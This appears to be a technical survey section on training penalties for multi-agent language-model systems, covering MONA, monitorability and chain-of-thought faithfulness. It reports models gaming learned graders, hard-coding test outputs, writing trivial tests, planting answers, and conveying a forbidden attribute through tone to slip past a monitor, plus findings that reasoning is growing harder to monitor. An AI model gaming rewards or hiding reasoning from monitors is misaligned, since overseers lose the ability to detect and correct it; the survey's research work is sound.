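Some penalties depend on a trained model that grades each step of the work. A grader's mistakes matter more in training than in ordinary use. Suppose it wrongly approves 5% of bad attempts. Among 16 bad attempts at one question, the chance that it approves at least one is

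$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 56\%$$

and the update then favours whichever attempts it approved. If the mistake depends on some feature of the text that the model can reproduce, that feature becomes more common, and the grader's real error rate rises.

Li and Shi cite earlier work in which models exploited learned graders or training collapsed. In one of these studies, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that adding up the scores for separate steps often led to collapse, and they recommend using the lowest score instead. When scores are summed, ten passable steps can outscore three excellent ones, but extra steps can't raise the lowest score.

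In their own test, Li and Shi compared a fixed rule with a judge that was the same model as the one being trained. The model had 1.7 billion parameters and handled simulated customer service. Measured against the rule, the judge caught every violation, and 94% of the cases it flagged were violations.

| Source of the penalty | Violations per episode | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.38 | 33% |
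| The model's current judgement | 0.94 | 0% |
| A frozen copy's judgement | 0.93 | 0% |

Li and Shi attribute the failure to the 6% of accusations that were wrong, because the frozen copy did no better even though its standards couldn't shift during training. The rule's advantage in task success is less certain than it looks, because its standard deviation over three runs was 47 points, the same as one complete success and two complete failures would produce.

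It is not obvious why 6% should matter so much, but the way training compares attempts may explain it. Suppose all eight attempts at a task commit the same violation. Under the fixed rule they score the same, so the update does nothing. If the judge wrongly accuses one attempt of a second violation, dividing by the standard deviation gives that attempt a score of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. The update then depends only on the judge's mistake. Such groups were probably common, since there was nearly one violation per episode throughout training.

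Li and Shi conclude that a model will learn to game a judge of this kind. In their customer service figures, though, the penalty had almost no effect. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward is a clearer case of a model gaming its reward.

In the airline test, the model's own judgement detected failed conversations better than the fixed rules did, with an F1 score of 0.63 compared with 0.23. (F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1.) But the same judgement left the model at zero when used as a training reward. This fits MacDermott's argument for keeping a good measure out of the training score.

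### Reasoning that looks acceptable

In 2025, OpenAI warned that models trained against a monitor of their reasoning could learn to hide misbehaviour. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that the same problem can arise when training evaluates only the output. It also reports that two changes to the training improved task performance and made the model easier to monitor.

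Researchers call this last property *monitorability*. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, defines it as how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. The paper argues that monitorability matters more than faithfulness for most practical purposes. For example, a reviewer can know that an agent is about to delete a database without a complete account of how it reached that decision.

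By the end of 2026, the institutions that study monitorability expected it to decline. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that several properties monitorability depends on are weakening in the models it tests before release. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the team had expected.

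One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified material out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

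Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI examined the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Better pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) and some changes to architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. Eight months earlier, the company published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026), which presented poor control as reassuring. Wang, Low and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they improve.

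This improvement makes the problem with the KL penalty more likely. When a model can do a task without written reasoning, the outcome reward no longer constrains the text, so a weak pressure from elsewhere can shape it. Golechha and colleagues list several pressures besides the KL penalty, including penalties on length and training a model to match a teacher's token probabilities.

There is some evidence that training can also improve monitorability. Tim Bakker and Usman Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The standard measure of this is mutual information. For a question $x$, reasoning $z$ and output $y$, it is the average of

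$$\log p(y \mid x, z) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

The difference is log 4, or about 1.39, if the reasoning raises the probability of the output from 20% to 80%, and zero if the reasoning leaves the probability unchanged.

The method needs no monitor during training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through earlier training or other researchers' methods. One of those models had been trained against a monitor. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been made less monitorable. But text can be as informative about a bad output as about a good one, so this reward, like the mismatch penalty, may make misbehaviour easier to see without making it rarer.

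### Telling the role from a substitute

*Monitoring Monitorability* sorts tests of readable reasoning into three kinds. The first changes the input and checks whether the reasoning reveals the effect, the second examines how the model solved the problem, and the third checks whether the output has a particular property. Similar tests would work for other components.

Inaction is the easiest substitute to detect, provided that the developer counts opportunities for violations as well as violations. Counting only violations would rank an agent that never takes a risky action, and may be useless, above a careful agent that commits one violation in 100 risky actions. A good test therefore includes tasks that require an action close to the forbidden one. If the rule is to confirm before a call, for example, the test would include tasks that the agent can complete only by confirming and then calling.

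If a language model judge supplied the penalty, testing with a second language model may not be enough, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. Causal importance would be a more independent measure for the models that Golechha and colleagues trained against mismatch. Choosing among finished models by their test scores can also favour models that exploit flaws in the test, so a developer who compares many training runs should reserve one measure for the final evaluation.

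Changing a component's inputs is most informative when its assigned role and the behaviour that replaced it would lead to different results. The evidence swap can therefore expose a Reader that answers from memory more clearly than one that guesses. After training with Role Anchor, the prompt is the input to change, because running the component under the neutral prompt would reveal a shortcut that had spread to both prompts.

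For components that work together, a developer can also change the partner. If the trained Decomposer works only with the Solver it trained with, the two have probably developed a private convention, like the translators who used "punk" for "child". The new Solver may simply be stronger, so the comparison should include the original Decomposer:

$$\text{share of gain carried over} = \frac{A(\text{trained, new}) - A(\text{original, new})}{A(\text{trained, old}) - A(\text{original, old})}$$

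where $A$ is the final accuracy of a Decomposer paired with a new or old Solver. For Cao and colleagues' unpenalised system, the gain with the old Solver was 31 points. If a new Solver scored 40% with the original Decomposer and 56% with the trained one, to invent a case, about half of the gain would have carried over. A strong Solver leaves less room for improvement, so new Solvers of about the same ability as the old one give the fairest test.

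But this wouldn't detect a planted answer, since any Solver can copy a name. A partner that deliberately gives a false first answer would reveal more. The final answer should change to match the false one if the second sub-question contains "#1", but will stay the same if the Decomposer has already identified the county.

| What the Decomposer does | Penalty on exact names | Accuracy with a new Solver | Final answer after a false first answer |
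|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the placeholder | low | holds up | follows the false answer |
| Plants the name | high | holds up | stays the same |
| Identifies the place without naming it | low | holds up | stays the same |
| Uses a private convention | low | falls | depends on the convention |

The test would need a comparison with the original Decomposer, because a weak Solver may get the second sub-question wrong regardless of its answer to the first. It should also count only final answers that are correct for the false county, since the Solver might also change its answer arbitrarily.

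## Ways to keep a role without penalising its loss

When a penalty for leaving a role conflicts with the outcome reward, a component earns the most reward by leaving its role in a way the penalty doesn't cover. Other methods remove the reward for leaving the role, or the opportunity to leave it.

### Cutting a step off from the final reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train each step of a task without crediting it for what later steps earn. In ordinary reinforcement learning, step $i$ of a task with $T$ steps gets credit for its own reward and all the later ones:

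$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Under MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), it gets only

$$r_i + a_i$$

where $a_i$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model or a fixed rule, but must not base its approval on what happened after the step. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

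Suppose an overseer approves any list of sub-questions that doesn't seem to contain an answer, and another developer applies a penalty of 1.5 for planted names. The Solver needs help to answer correctly.

| Sub-questions | Final answer | Outcome reward minus penalty | Approval alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the county | correct | −0.5 | 0 |
| Identify the county without naming it | correct | 1 | 1 |
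| Use the placeholder | wrong | 0 | 1 |

Neither developer notices the disguised answer. The penalty makes it the best choice, while approval alone gives it no advantage over the placeholder. Daniel Kokotajlo objected to combining process and outcome rewards, and MONA does not apply the outcome reward to the first step.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated loan applications. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in that text. In the data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses gave the correct decision 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average score without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

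MONA reached roughly 0.4, and ordinary training exceeded that. The monitor's penalty applied in both cases and fell below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. A stronger penalty would hardly have changed the result of ordinary training, because the monitor found almost nothing to penalise.

The model trained in the ordinary way had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher, it described a $5,000 loan as small compared with her income. For an English teacher with identical finances, it stressed how little disposable income she had. When the team switched the nationalities and changed nothing else, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not.

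Like the Decomposer's sub-questions, the summary here passes forbidden help to the next step. In *Optimization around Control*, Farquhar expects similar behaviour wherever early steps lead to a decision scored for correctness and something the developer forbids would improve that decision. MONA reduced accuracy on the loans by at most 30 percentage points, and the team knows that all of the lost accuracy depended on nationality because they built the data that way. Cao and colleagues can't be as sure what the accuracy their Decomposer lost depended on.

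The experiment doesn't establish that the penalty taught the model to hide anything. In one version, the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still conveyed nationality only through tone. The team suspects that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

In a second experiment, cutting off the later reward led to better programs. A model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. When asked to sort a list, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA models scored lower on their own tests but higher on held-out tests. The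 team had prompted the models to program badly at first to leave room for improvement, so the size of the gain may not carry over to normal use.

### What the overseer can't foresee

MONA loses accuracy when a good plan looks bad to the overseer. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. A model trained with MONA would have difficulty learning such a move, because an overseer would have no reason to approve it.

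Farquhar and colleagues prove that the loss can be zero in principle. If the approval for each action equals the future reward that an optimal policy would earn after it, MONA also finds an optimal policy. If the approval equals what some expert would go on to earn, MONA does at least as well as that expert. The loss therefore depends on the overseer's foresight. The team doesn't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can still usually detect and correct their cheating.

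Nobody seems to have tried MONA on a Decomposer. The overseer would need to know which questions a Solver with half a billion parameters can answer. A Decomposer could legitimately learn to write simpler questions for a weak Solver, but the evidence that simpler questions work is the Solver's success, which MONA excludes from the Decomposer's reward.

MONA also does not prevent shortcuts that take only one step. For example, a program can still pass its tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. The Reader performs the last step in its system and receives the outcome reward directly, so MONA would not stop it from answering from memory.

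### Withholding the passages

A Decomposer that never sees the passages can't pass on exact names or disguised clues from them, so nobody has to define or measure planting. *AttriSwarm* (2026) describes a system that finds the parts of document pages that support an answer, with similar limits on what its agents see. Its leading agent writes search queries before the system retrieves any pages, and each agent that marks evidence sees only one page and one query.

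The information must not reach the next component by another route. In the loan task, the deciding step had no access to the original application, but it still received the nationality from the previous step, which had access to everything.

A Decomposer without passages could still plant answers from memory. This would probably help little on Cao and colleagues' questions, since the unpenalised system's accuracy fell to 5% when they removed the passages from the whole system. But that Decomposer had been trained with passages it could copy from, and one trained without them would have a stronger incentive to plant guesses.

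The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how far good sub-questions rely on the passages. In the Imperial example, the Decomposer first asked, "Where is Imperial, Texas located?", although the original question didn't mention Texas. That detail is useful because California also has a city called Imperial, and it doesn't reveal the county. The passages can also determine which sub-questions have an answer. Suppose a user asks when a novelist married, and the documents give the date only in her husband's biography. A Decomposer that can read them would ask whom she married and then when he married, but one that can't might ask directly for her wedding date, which the Solver could fail to find.

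On MuSiQue, the loss may be small because the questions are made by joining simpler ones, so their wording usually reveals the steps. The Solver would still be weak. Cao and colleagues didn't test a system in which only the Solver sees the passages, and its accuracy would help interpret the drop in accuracy under their penalty. A score near the 29.7% they measured with Role Anchor would suggest that the Solver was the main limit, while a much higher score would suggest that the penalty had blocked legitimate learning as well as planting.

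Some designers want one component to pass on what it has found. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system whose main agent includes relevant evidence in its instructions to subagents, so that they don't need its full history. If that agent had found a relevant county's name, putting it in the instructions would be part of its job.

A developer can't withhold the Reader's own memory, but could make it less useful, for example by changing facts in some training passages and scoring answers against the changed facts. The outcome reward would then favour reading, but the evidence swap would no longer be an independent test.

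### Freezing some of the components

Freezing a component's weights prevents it from drifting. According to Zeng and colleagues, Moonshot froze the subagents of Kimi K2.5 to avoid unstable training and uncertainty about which agent to credit for a result. Wu and colleagues point out that frozen subagents can't adapt to the main agent. They add that the main agent learns to work with the old subagents, so problems can arise if the developer later uses the newly trained model for both roles.

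Lee, Cho and Kiela trained pairs of models to translate French into German through English. They compared freezing the model that wrote English with rewarding it for keeping to its role. Freezing it preserved its English best, but the final German score was more than five points lower than when both models trained with the added rewards.

A trained component can also exploit a frozen one. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based each summary's approval on the decision a frozen model made after reading it. The agent quickly learned to convey nationality through tone, because tone also affected the frozen model's decisions. Freezing one side prevents only codes that both sides have to learn, like "punk" for "child".

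Freezing the Solver would therefore not stop the Decomposer from planting names, because a frozen Solver can still copy them. It makes more sense to freeze the component whose role matters. After fine-tuning, the Reader already followed swapped evidence about as well as it did after training with Role Anchor. Cao and colleagues could have frozen it at that point and trained only the model that writes search queries. The Reader would then miss any further improvement in answering from passages. Comparing the system's accuracy with the 38.0% under Role Anchor would show whether the penalty is worth the extra complexity.

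### Choosing which attempts to learn from

Developers can also use a process score to choose which attempts the model learns from, without adding it to the reward. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) do this for mathematics in *Beyond Correctness*, using a model that grades each step of a solution. This is a different paper from the study of search models with the same main title.

The team wants to filter out correct answers with bad reasoning. In one example, the task is to find a counterfeit among coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The solution starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins, which is useless because the two sides should differ anyway, but it still gives the correct minimum of two weighings. The team had Claude judge a sample of solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model, and Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct ones.

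The method generates more attempts than it needs and discards the correct ones with the lowest average step scores. It keeps wrong attempts either at random or by choosing those with the worst steps. The second option avoids discouraging good steps that happened to end in a wrong answer. The method also keeps the numbers of correct and wrong attempts as equal as possible. The remaining attempts receive the ordinary outcome reward.

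The filter is fairly weak. Discarding half of the correct solutions removed 65.88% of those with flawed reasoning, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. The share of correct solutions with flawed reasoning therefore fell from 26% to about 18%, and roughly two thirds of the discarded solutions had sound reasoning.

*Beyond Correctness* reports final accuracy more than 4% higher than with methods that add the step scores to the reward. It compares them directly on the same tasks, but takes the weight for the added scores, 0.8, from another paper, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Its method possibly does better because a wrong answer can't earn credit through a high score from the grader. Among correct answers, though, the model learns more from those the grader scores highly, so it could still learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

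Wu and colleagues use a similar idea for agents that share a task. A language model labels each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report can receive the team's credit but not its blame, and the reverse holds for a harmful report. A neutral report can receive either. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, this raised accuracy by 2.49 points compared with giving all the agents the same credit. It also cut the number of tool calls that had to run one after another by 24.5%.

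Their labels measure usefulness, so an accurate planted answer might count as helpful. A developer could instead label whether each attempt keeps to the role. Suppose a Decomposer makes four attempts, and the developer labels those that plant an answer "harmful" and the others "helpful". The table shows each attempt's reward minus the group average, before and after applying this rule.

| Attempt | Plants the answer? | If B fails | If B succeeds |
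|---|---|---|---|
| A (succeeds) | yes | +0.5 → 0 | +0.25 → 0 |
| B | no | −0.5 → 0 | +0.25 → +0.25 |
| C (succeeds) | yes | +0.5 → 0 | +0.25 → 0 |
| D (fails) | no | −0.5 → 0 | −0.75 → 0 |

If B succeeds, it is the only attempt that the update makes more likely. If every honest attempt fails, the update does nothing, whereas a strong penalty would favour B and D despite their wrong answers. The rule therefore avoids rewarding the Decomposer for honest sub-questions that fail, but the Decomposer would learn slowly if honest sub-questions rarely worked. It would also receive full credit for any disguised clue that the judge missed. Wu and colleagues compared their rule with shared credit, but not with a penalty.

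### Changing the update and leaving the reward alone

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) try to prevent a model from taking its answer straight from the prompt and writing reasoning that has no effect. The model writes its attempts normally and the rewards stay the same, but they apply one of four changes to how the model learns from them during the update.

| Change | What happens during the update |
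|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer can't draw directly on the prompt, only on the reasoning |
| Gradient mask | The answer can draw on the prompt, but training doesn't directly strengthen that link |
| CoT Gradient | Only the reasoning text contributes directly to the change in weights |
| FACT | Training distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt, so relying on it works less well |

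In one experiment, arithmetic problems came with a hint such as "A Stanford professor guessed 12", which was right 75% of the time. Accuracy levelled off near 75% with ordinary training and with most of the four changes to it, as it would if the models copied the hint. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. All four changes made it mention hints more often, and CoT Gradient also made it substantially more accurate when the hint was wrong.

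Jia and colleagues also altered the hint in either the prompt or the reasoning and measured which change affected the answer more. During ordinary training, the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the reasoning had roughly as much effect as the prompt or more, so the models were using what their reasoning said about the hint, not just mentioning it.

The changes didn't stop cheating when models repaired faulty programs. With every method, the models passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, because they often listed the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. Their reasoning almost never revealed this after ordinary training or training with the gradient mask, but revealed it much more often with the other three changes.

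The best evidence on accuracy comes from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, where CoT Gradient matched the accuracy of normal training throughout. When the team later added wrong hints, the CoT Gradient model and the normally trained model followed them about equally often. The CoT Gradient model's reasoning reflected the hint in about 90% of those cases, while the normally trained model's reasoning did so less often as training went on.

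This result is better than the Decomposer's, but Jia and colleagues compared their changes only with ordinary training, not with a penalty on the same tasks. A fair comparison would need several runs of each method. *Steering RL Training*, which tests several ways to stop models from exploiting their rewards, found that repeated runs were critical for judging whether a method works.

The approach also suits a chain of thought better than it suits a Decomposer, because it makes the answer depend more on the text before it. A chain of thought is meant to shape the answer, but the Decomposer's sub-questions already determined too much of it, so the same change could encourage planting. In the program repair task, models wrote the list of expected outputs in their reasoning and then repeated it in the answer, much as the Solver can copy a planted name.
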